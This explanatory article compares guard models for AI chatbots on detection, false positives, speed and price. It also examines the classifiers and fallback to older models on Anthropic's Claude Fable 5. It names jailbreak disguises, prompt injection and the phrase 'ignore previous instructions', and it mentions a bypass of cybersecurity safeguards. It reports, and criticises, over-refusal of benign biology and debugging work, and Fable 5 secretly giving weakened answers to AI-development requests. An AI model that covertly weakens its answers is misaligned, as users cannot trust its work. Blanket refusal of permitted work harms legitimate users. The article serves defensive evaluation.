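Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build checks around models they own, but most companies that offer a chatbot buy access to another company's model. They receive the model's text but not its activations, so they cannot use probes. They can instead run an open guard model on rented processors, pay a moderation service for each check, or prompt a general-purpose model to judge the text. These options differ more than tenfold in price and speed, and the more expensive ones are not reliably better at detection.

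### How BELLS-O compares guards

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on four measures: detection rate (100% minus the miss rate), false positives, seconds per check and price. Some are specialised guard models. The others are general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2, which all received the same short instruction to output 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text.

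The content tests use undisguised requests. One contains 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. Another pairs 1,300 prompts with answers to test output checks. For the jailbreak tests, the researchers disguised 720 prompts using methods such as encoding, translation into rare languages and role-play, which produced 6,406 prompts. They added 9,069 prompts from BET (a tool that can stack several disguises on one request) and four public datasets.

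In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the other systems, on a test partly written by another Mistral model. The researchers suspected that it was recognising the style of its own model family. After they had a different model reword the synthetic prompts, the Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A company that writes its own test prompts with a language model could pick the wrong guard, because the test may favour guards from the same family.

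The tests contain no borderline prompts, so the false-positive rates on direct requests cover only prompts that almost anyone would call harmless. The rates are also imprecise because there were only 300 harmless prompts. Even if the measured rate is zero, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

The paper's public leaderboard weights the four measures equally when ranking systems, though users can change the weights, according to *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the project page of CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind the benchmark. The paper itself keeps the measures separate. ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard from Google, shows why. It takes 0.03 seconds, costs very little and flagged no harmless prompts, but it missed 82% of the harmful ones.

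### Content moderation: the price depends on who runs the guard

The table shows some of the results for input checks on direct requests. Prices are for checks made one at a time.

| System | Type | Detection | False positives | Seconds per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised, self-hosted | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
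| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised, hosted | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.493 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised, hosted | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised, hosted | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Azure's text analysis | Specialised, hosted | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed | Not given |

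The results for output checks were similar. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of harmful answers and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, both without a false positive. Ministral 3B caught 96.1% but flagged 6.9% of harmless answers. In both tests, the differences in detection between the top specialised and general systems were not statistically significant.

An earlier abstract by Waibl and colleagues, covering 28 systems, reported a larger advantage for specialised guards. It put their detection rate at about 95%, against 94% for the best general models, and described their checks as 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper. The revised paper still finds similar detection rates, but puts the speed advantage at about five times and no longer finds a general price advantage. Qwen3Guard, which performed best on input checks, costs twice as much per check as gpt-oss-120b if the company runs it on an H100 processor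 that handles one request at a time.

Processing requests in large batches makes each check much cheaper but slower. When the researchers ran Qwen3Guard on a cheaper A100 processor in batches of 512, the price fell from 12.9 cents per thousand checks to 0.4 cents. At the measured 10.3 milliseconds per prompt, a full batch takes about five seconds, and each request has to wait for the others in its batch. A company therefore can't get this price with the 0.19-second delay in the table. With smaller batches, both the price and the delay would fall somewhere in between.

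A company that rents its own processor also pays when nobody is using it. At the $1.50 an hour that the researchers paid, an A100 costs about $1,100 a month. The same money would buy about 17 million checks from gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company. Below that monthly volume, the hosted model is cheaper, even before counting the engineers needed to keep the guard running.

Detection rates also vary widely by category, which an average doesn't show. In a single run, Azure's service caught at least 90% of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm prompts, but only 13% of privacy violations and 7% of requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's moderation service caught 38% of prompts in the category that includes scams and phishing. A bank worried about fraud should therefore compare services on that category instead of using the overall ranking.

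With a general-purpose model, the result depends on the instruction as much as on the model. In a separate comparison, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Some models also fail to give a verdict; the smaller gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for 19.7% of the input prompts, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of a 0 or a 1. A developer has to decide in advance how to handle such requests, because blocking them all adds false positives and letting them all pass gives attackers a way through.

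A guard model's performance can change after a company has chosen it. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on input prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because its maker updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 points for reasons the researchers could not identify. Companies that use a hosted guard therefore need to keep testing it, even when the model's name stays the same.

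### Disguised requests and hidden instructions

General-purpose models do better against jailbreaks. The next table shows results averaged over four datasets for detection and three for false positives. The harmless prompts in these tests are ordinary questions disguised as jailbreaks.

| System | Detection | False positives | Seconds per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
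| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 17.9% | 1.81 | $0.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 | $1.25 |
| PIGuard (specialised) | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.07 |

The specialised detectors seem to react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. Whether that is an error depends on the company's policy. A bank may decide that customers have no need to tell the model to ignore all previous rules, and block every message that does so, even if it only asks about opening hours. A site for fiction writers can't block every disguised request, because its users come for role-play. Lakera Guard would be a problem for both, since it also flagged a fifth of the undisguised harmless prompts.

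GPT-5.2 costs about 16 times as much as PIGuard, which is within the earlier abstract's range of 10 to 50 times for frontier models compared with specialised detectors on this task. GPT-5 nano, however, costs slightly less than PIGuard and detects almost as many attacks as GPT-5.2, but it is slow. Newer or larger models in the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms and often caught no more attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but missed more attacks.

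A company that uses another provider's model as a guard also inherits that provider's safety checks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked Claude Sonnet 4.6 from replying to 3,968 of 21,277 jailbreak and prompt-injection test prompts, and 266 of the blocked prompts were harmless. Waibl and colleagues counted each block as a verdict of "harmful". Without these blocks, Sonnet's false-positive rate on the jailbreak tests falls from 14.4% to 3.5%, so most of its false alarms on those tests came from Anthropic's classifiers.

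The comparison has no results for Qwen3Guard on disguised requests, an option many developers would want, because the researchers tested every specialised system except Lakera Guard only on its main task. An output check might partly avoid the problem of disguise, because the answer to a disguised request is often in plain language. No system that a company could realistically deploy handled text drawn as pictures made of characters. Of 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of these attacks.

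The ranking reverses again for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false positives, while the best general model caught 69.2%. The test was somewhat unfair to the general models, because the researchers asked them to look for harm and many of the injected instructions were harmless in themselves. On a dataset with more openly malicious instructions, GPT-5.2 caught 96%. A developer could probably narrow the gap by asking a general model to look for injection directly.

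A main model that can recognise harmful requests may still need a separate check. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the benchmark's predecessor, warns that a model will often answer a question even when it flags the same question as harmful. Judging a request and responding to it are different tasks, so a second call to the same model can catch requests that its safety training lets through.

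### What a stricter check costs ordinary users

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that any reduction in missed harm brings more false positives, less useful answers or longer waits. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells guards, and they included its product in their tests, so its good results need independent confirmation. Their figures for other companies' products are more useful.

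Two large cloud services made opposite mistakes. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score of 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks, but only 0.112 on a public collection of ready-made ChatGPT instructions, which the researchers used as harmless examples. Because that collection contained only harmless prompts, a score of 0.112 means that Bedrock let through about 6% of them. Azure's service scored 0.995 on the harmless prompts and 0.077 on the jailbreaks. Different settings might have changed both results, but a company that switched on either service without testing it could get a check that suits its needs badly.

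The researchers also tried three instructions for general-purpose models: a simple one, a detailed one that defined each kind of harm, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Instruction | F1: WildJailbreak | F1: advanced jailbreaks | F1: PHTest | Seconds per check on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
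| Simple | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.59 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.895 | 0.949 | 0.821 | 1.86 |

Replacing the simple instruction with the detailed one improved detection considerably, with almost no loss on PHTest, and added a sixth of a second of delay. Adding reasoning improved detection less, tripled the delay and produced many more false positives. The trade-off that Kumar and colleagues describe therefore applies to a check that already works well, but a poorly configured check can often improve with little downside.

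### Putting a cheaper classifier first

A developer can also put a very small classifier in front of the guard model, as Majhi and colleagues did in their three-stage cascade. The first stage applies pattern rules. The second is LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees that runs on an ordinary processor. The third is Mamba-130M, a small language model.

| System | F1: familiar attacks | F1: attacks with altered characters | F1: attacks from new sources | Milliseconds, familiar attacks |
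|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 | 49 |
| Mamba-130M alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 24 |
| Full cascade | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.573 | 33 |

The cascade did worse on familiar attacks than either of its main parts alone. The pattern rules caused nearly all of this loss. They made the final decision on 18% of prompts before those prompts could reach LightGBM, so no later stage could correct the rules' mistakes. The cascade was also slower than Mamba-130M.

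Mamba-130M scored 0.981 on new sources, but 97% of that test set is attacks, so a classifier that flags everything would score 0.985. The published precision and recall imply that Mamba-130M flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the set.

On attacks from new sources, the researchers estimate that the cascade would cost $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for Mamba-130M alone. This saving is tiny for most developers. If the main model costs one cent per exchange, a million exchanges cost $10,000, and the cascade saves about $3. A company with no graphics processors may have a better reason to use an ordinary processor. The simplest classifier in the study takes 3.4 milliseconds and costs $0.17 per million requests.

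Like Google's cascade, this one escalates only uncertain scores, and the developer sets the range with a margin around the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, prompts that LightGBM scores from 0.35 to 0.65 go to Mamba-130M. The researchers compared this margin with a narrower one of 0.05:

| Test | F1: margin 0.05 | F1: margin 0.15 | Milliseconds: margin 0.05 | Milliseconds: margin 0.15 |
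|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 0.911 | 0.912 | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| Altered characters | 0.943 | 0.941 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| New sources | 0.478 | 0.573 | 39.4 | 42.9 |

On the kinds of attack LightGBM had learned to recognise, the wider margin added a millisecond or two and hardly changed accuracy. It helped on new sources, but couldn't catch the many attacks that LightGBM confidently labelled harmless.

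The same margin fails badly on toxic comments, where the cascade escalated 99.5% of the samples. The researchers blame a decision threshold far from 0.5. If the threshold were 0.1, for example, the margin would cover every score up to 0.25, which could include almost all harmless comments. Escalation also makes the results worse, because Mamba-130M lost much of its ability to detect toxicity when it was later trained on jailbreaks. Its published results imply that it flags about 35% of harmless comments. A developer who reuses a cascade for a new kind of content therefore has to set the margin again and check that the last stage can classify that content.

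Ready-made guards can fail in a similar way when developers use them for tasks they weren't built for. Llama Guard 3, a content moderator, caught none of the jailbreaks in this study, because phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" fit none of its harm categories. PromptGuard, which Meta built to detect attacks, wrongly flagged 95% of harmless prompts in the test with familiar attacks.

### Checking an answer while the user waits

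Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. An output check has to either pause the stream or check text that the user can already see. Suppose the main model takes 0.6 seconds to start, then writes 600 tokens at 100 tokens per second, and each check takes 0.2 seconds.

If the system waits for the whole answer before checking it, the user sees nothing for 6.8 seconds. The check reads the answer once, with all of its context, but the chatbot feels much slower.

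The system can instead check the answer in 50-token pieces and release each one when it passes, as the default mode of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails does with streamed answers. The user sees the first text after 1.3 seconds. The system can check each piece while the model writes the next, so the delay doesn't build up. But the answer needs 12 checks instead of one. If each check rereads the answer from the beginning to keep the context, the guard reads 3,900 tokens instead of 600. Checking each piece alone avoids the rereading, but misses harm that is only clear from several pieces together.

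Asynchronous checking removes the wait by showing the text at once and checking it in the background. The user sees the first word after 0.6 seconds, the same as with no check. If a harmful passage begins at the start of a piece, the user sees about 70 tokens of it, or roughly 50 words, before the system can stop. Of those tokens, 50 appear while the piece fills up and 20 during the check. Removing the text from the screen afterwards doesn't help if the user has copied it or another program has already received it.

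The acceptable delay in catching harmful text depends on the harm. The first fifty words of a long weapons protocol may be of little use to a reader, and a company can apologize for an insult. A leaked password or home address does all its damage in the first few words, so a company that wants to prevent such leaks has to hold the text back until it has been checked.

An agent's action can be harder to undo than a sentence. A system can safely let an agent read a public web page while a check is still running, but it should wait for the result before letting the agent delete a file or send a payment.

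### The bill for one chat turn and for a 50-step task

This example uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, at the list prices Waibl and colleagues recorded of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In the chat turn, the model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions, history and question, and writes a 600-token answer. The turn costs 1.2 cents.

In the agent task, the model starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions. At each of 50 steps, it writes 200 tokens and receives a 300-token result from a tool, such as a search engine. It rereads the growing history at every step, so it processes 712,500 input tokens in total. The task costs about $2.29 without a discount for repeated text.

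One guard checks the model's input and output in series at every turn or step, reading only the new text. The table uses the prices, delays and false-positive rates from the content tests in *BELLS-O*. It assumes that the developer's texts are about as long as the benchmark's and that errors are independent.

| Guard | Chat turn: checks | Chat turn: added wait | Chat turn: false block | 50 steps: checks | 50 steps: added wait | 50 steps: at least one false block |
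|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.02 cents | 0.3 s | None observed | 1.1 cents | 16 s | None observed; up to 73% possible |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.02 cents | 1.5 s | 0.5% | 0.9 cents | 74 s | 22% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.004 cents | 0.9 s | 8.5% | 0.2 cents | 44 s | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 cents | 2.2 s | 0.3% | 7.2 cents | 108 s | 14% |

Even GPT-5.2, the most expensive guard in the table, adds only 12% to the cost of the chat turn and 3% to the cost of the agent task. The other three add less than 2% to either. The Qwen3Guard figures assume a processor that is always busy, so a small company would pay more.

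A commercial service that charges by length can cost more than any of these. Azure bills for each record of up to 1,000 characters, and the price in *BELLS-O* works out at about 0.076 cents per full record. A 100-token question fits into one record and a 600-token answer needs three, so checking both costs 0.3 cents. That is a quarter of the main model's cost and about 18 times the cost of using gpt-oss-120b. For the agent task, the checks cost about 11 cents, but they would add only 7 seconds in total at the 0.07 seconds per check that Kuamr and colleagues measured.

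The bill would also rise sharply if the guard had to read the agent's whole history to recognise an attack spread over several steps. Reading all 712,500 tokens once would cost about 11 cents with gpt-oss-120b and $1.25 with GPT-5.2. If both the input and output checks read the full history, using GPT-5.2 as the guard would cost more than using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model.

The added wait is a bigger problem than the price. If the agent takes 2.6 seconds per step, the task takes 130 seconds without checks or tool delays, and checking with GPT-5.2 would add 108 seconds. Running the input check in parallel with the main model would save much of that added time, as long as the agent waits for both verdicts before it acts.

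False blocks are the most serious cost for long tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, a chat user would see about one false block every 200 turns, but more than a fifth of agent tasks would have at least one. If a block forces the agent to start again, it wastes about 80 cents of the main model's work on average. Averaged over all tasks, that is about 18 cents per task, around 20 times the price of the checks.

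These percentages are very uncertain because a false-positive rate of 0.3% in *BELLS-O* is one prompt out of 300. Qwen3Guard flagged no harmless text in either test, but if its true false-positive rate were 1.3%, the upper end of the uncertainty range, 73% of 50-step tasks would hit a false block. With so few prompts, the benchmark can rule out Ministral 3B for this job but can't confirm that Qwen3Guard is suitable.

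Errors within one task are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that works on the same file for 50 steps may trigger the guard at every step or not at all. If the errors for gpt-oss-120b coincided completely across steps, they would affect only about 0.5% of tasks instead of 22%, but retrying would not help those users. *BELLS-O* did not test agents, and its harmless prompts are everyday requests. A coding agent's text is full of commands, error messages and security settings, and a guard could easily make more mistakes on such material.

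To keep the chance of a false block below 5% over 100 checks, a guard needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per check. Confirming such a low rate takes roughly 6,000 harmless examples, which a developer could collect from its own agent's logs.

A developer can also reduce the number of checks. If only ten of the 50 steps bring in text from outside or take an action that is hard to undo, checking just those steps with gpt-oss-120b would lower the chance of a false block from 22% to 5% and the added wait from 74 seconds to 15. The other 40 steps would depend on the main model's safety training, and an injected instruction that got past the guard once could influence all of them.

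## Claude Fable 5: broad classifiers and fallback to a weaker model

A wrongly blocked request is less of a problem for the user if a second model can answer it. Anthropic relied on this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It gave the model classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests, and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most of the blocked requests. Anthropic made the classifiers stricter in July and narrower in August and September. Outside testers measured some of the effects on users.

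### What the classifiers cover

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of vetted organisations. At launch, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. The system card also disclosed a restriction on requests about building advanced AI models.

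The cybersecurity checks use a probe followed by a guard model, like the newest Constitutional Classifiers. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 in July, it published a list of the security work that these checks should and should not stop:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block |
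| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, analysing logs, security training | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign requests, and calls this the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, any request that should score 60 or more is dangerous, and scores can be wrong by up to 15 points. With a threshold of 60, a dangerous request that should score 65 could score 55 and pass. A threshold of 45 would catch it, but would also block many harmless requests that score between 45 and 60. The margin also helps against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that lowers every score by 10 points would let through requests that normally score between 45 and 55, most of which are harmless.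 According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

A more accurate classifier would need a smaller margin, but it could not solve the problem of high-risk dual use. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, may send exactly the same request as a criminal. Only the tester has permission, but the text of the request can't prove who wrote it.

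In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost all queries when it launched Fable 5. Its older classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

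### Why a fallback costs less than a refusal

When a weaker model answers as a fallback, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and show a notice naming the model that answered.

Tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, show roughly how many tasks a fallback can save. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% with their help and 79.03% if those 23 tasks count as failures, so 16 of the 23 succeeded. All 16 would have failed if the system had only refused. The success rate was 70% on tasks that involved a fallback and 86% on the others, which Fable 5.1 did by itself, but the flagged tasks may have been harder.

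Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't do the same harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test in which models try to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A flagged user who gets Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of the dangerous ability but still has a capable general assistant.

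This requirement can also prevent the fallback from being upgraded as newer models appear. Fable 5.1 sends flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5 but sends flagged security requests to the older Opus 4.8. A likely reason is that Opus 5 produced working attacks in 52.4% of trials on the Firefox test. As a result, a programmer whose harmless request is flagged as a security risk gets an older model than a patient whose question about a lab result is flagged as biology.

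For customers who build their own products on Fable 5, the fallback is off by default. The API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and the developer has to retry it on another model or switch on Anthropic's fallback option. According to the developer site claudekit, Anthropic does not charge for a request refused before the model has produced any output. But a classifier may stop an agent after hours of paid work.

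LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused well into an analysis unrelated to biosecurity. In 40% of mid-analysis refusals, the model had opened a file in a common format for data on individual cells. The classifiers may have reacted to the data rather than the question, so rewording the question might not have helped. LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback model to avoid losing the work already done.

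### From 5% of sessions to 0.26% of requests

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. To convert this into a rate per request, let p be the chance that any one request is flagged and n the number of requests in a session. If flags are independent, the share of sessions with at least one fallback is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% with 20 requests per session gives p = 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. That is roughly five times the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported for its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison depends heavily on session length. With five requests per session, p would be about 1%, and with 100 it would be about 0.05%, roughly the same as the older system's rate.

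Flags probably come in clusters, which would make the true share of flagged requests higher. If 5% of sessions were affected and each had four flagged requests out of 20, 1% of all requests would be flagged. But Anthropic gives 5% as an upper limit, so fewer sessions may have been affected.

An average across all users also hides large differences between them. Suppose biologists and security staff account for 3% of sessions and see a fallback in 90% of them, while everyone else sees one in 1% of sessions. The overall rate would be 3.7%, within Anthropic's figure, even though the specialists could hardly use the model for their own work.

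Outside tests suggest the real distribution was about as uneven. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high refusal rate overall and one close to 100% on biology and security questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that tests models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Claude Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. Anthropic had expected the frustration and acknowledged that it would particularly affect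 legitimate biology users.

LatchBio's experience with Fable 5.1 shows that the burden of refusals can be uneven even within biology. The model refused less often when the task involved common laboratory organisms, building data pipelines, or processing genomes without interpreting them. A bioinformatician who interprets results could therefore meet many more refusals than a colleague who writes pipelines.

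### A restriction that users could not see

The restriction on AI development worked differently at first. When Fable 5 detected a request about work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If traffic means requests, that is 300 per million, about a ninth of the 0.26% estimated above.

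Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to stop the companies most willing to break those terms.

The reaction was much larger than one would expect from the estimate of 0.03%. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own project to develop an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hinder people who apply AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

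Anthropic apologised, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. By June 11, the revised system card described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

Hiding a false positive makes it more harmful to the user. Someone who sees a fallback notice can reword the request, try another company's model or report the mistake. Without the notice, they may take a weakened answer for the model's best effort and spend days building on a poor design. The 0.03% also leaves out everyone who received a normal answer but could no longer be sure of it. Hiding false positives would also have hurt Anthropic, because it needs error reports to improve its classifiers and people can't report errors they don't know about.

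A visible restriction has a drawback for Anthropic, since a competitor can learn from it which requests to disguise. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

### Which model earned the score?

Fallbacks also make benchmark results harder to interpret, because a score for Fable 5 may include answers from Opus 4.8. Testers had to choose whether to measure what a user receives or what Fable 5 does by itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results of both kinds. The table adds Vals AI's later result for Fable 5.1.

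| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The change in scoring moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered at least the missing 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 refused at least that many. Refusing these exam questions protected almost nobody. Fable 5's result on Vals AI's main index, which covers several kinds of professional work, hardly changed, presumably because few of its tasks involve biology or security.

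Both columns are accurate. The first applies to people who use Anthropic's apps, and the second applies to API customers who have not enabled fallback. A biology company in the second group would have paid for a leading model that answered little more than half the questions on a science exam correctly.

Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. The testers ran it in Claude Code, which passed refused work to Opus 4.8, sometimes mid-task, and they scored the result rather than counting the refusal as a failure. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

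Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and the combined score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. These numbers do not quite agree, because the combined score should be 21.0% if Opus 4.8 took over 35% of the tasks, and a score of 22.0% would require a share of about 15%. At the 35% share, counting refusals as failures would have reduced the score to about 15%, so the fallback preserved much of the model's value here too.

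Anthropic's own tests have similar complications. In the results it published with Fable 5.1, the new model scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, up from 17.1% for Fable 5. But Fable 5 received a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, while Fable 5.1 received credit for answers from the fallback models. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the difference in scoring.

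Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 avoids most of these problems, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with fallback answers included. Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards apparently lowered its score by about five percentage points, although some of the gap could be chance.

Measurements of the classifier's false-positive rate can soon be out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0's independent test using harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

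### The price of a suspected miss

Fable 5's safeguards did well in pre-release tests. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The classifiers also flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often worked on the task for some time before the classifiers stopped it.

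Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

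Anthropic maintains that the bypass reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. In its tests, weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the miss had enormous consequences despite causing almost no harm.

The suspension made Fable 5 unavailable in every session for 19 days. At a fallback rate of 5%, the classifiers would take 380 days to affect as many sessions. The two are roughly comparable because users could turn to Anthropic's other models in either case. A company that has been through such a suspension has a strong reason to accept more false positives, even to catch requests that are not very dangerous.

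Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag ordinary coding and debugging more often. Flagged requests still went to Opus 4.8.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an idea of the downside of these checks. Mercor, which makes tests of professional work, ran the relaunched model on the same benchmarks it had used in June.

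| Test | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software engineering: debugging from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The two software scores averaged 65.5% in June and 54.8% after the relaunch. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead over the fallback model shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. Diagnosing a failure can look much like searching a system for weaknesses, which may explain why the new classifier affected debugging but not professional services tasks. Mercor compared only two runs of the model, and other changes may have contributed, but a drop of 19 points on one half of the software test and 2 on the other is hard to explain by chance.

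### How Anthropic narrowed the classifiers

On August 7, Anthropic released a revised biology classifier and said it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The new version allowed most everyday questions about health, lab results and school biology, and more clinical work by healthcare professionals. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

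The 85% figure covers only biology-related fallbacks, so the benefit to a user depends on what share of their fallbacks involve biology. If biology caused 80% of someone's fallbacks, the total would fall by 68%. If it caused 10%, as it might for a programmer, the total would fall by 8.5%. When Anthropic repeated the figure in September, it was describing harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That is a narrower group than all biology fallbacks, so the reduction for biology as a whole may be smaller.

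Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It did not publish a miss rate, and said only that it had checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from that improvement and how much from accepting more risk.

Anthropic announced a new version on September 1 in *Made with Fable 5.1*, and said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, a task more common among attackers, who often don't have the source. Penetration testing and writing exploits also remain blocked.

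The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure from fewer interventions. If Anthropic used to block a security engineer's search for flaws intentionally and now allows it, the engineer sees the same result as if a false positive had been fixed, but interventions have fallen without correcting any mistake by the classifier.

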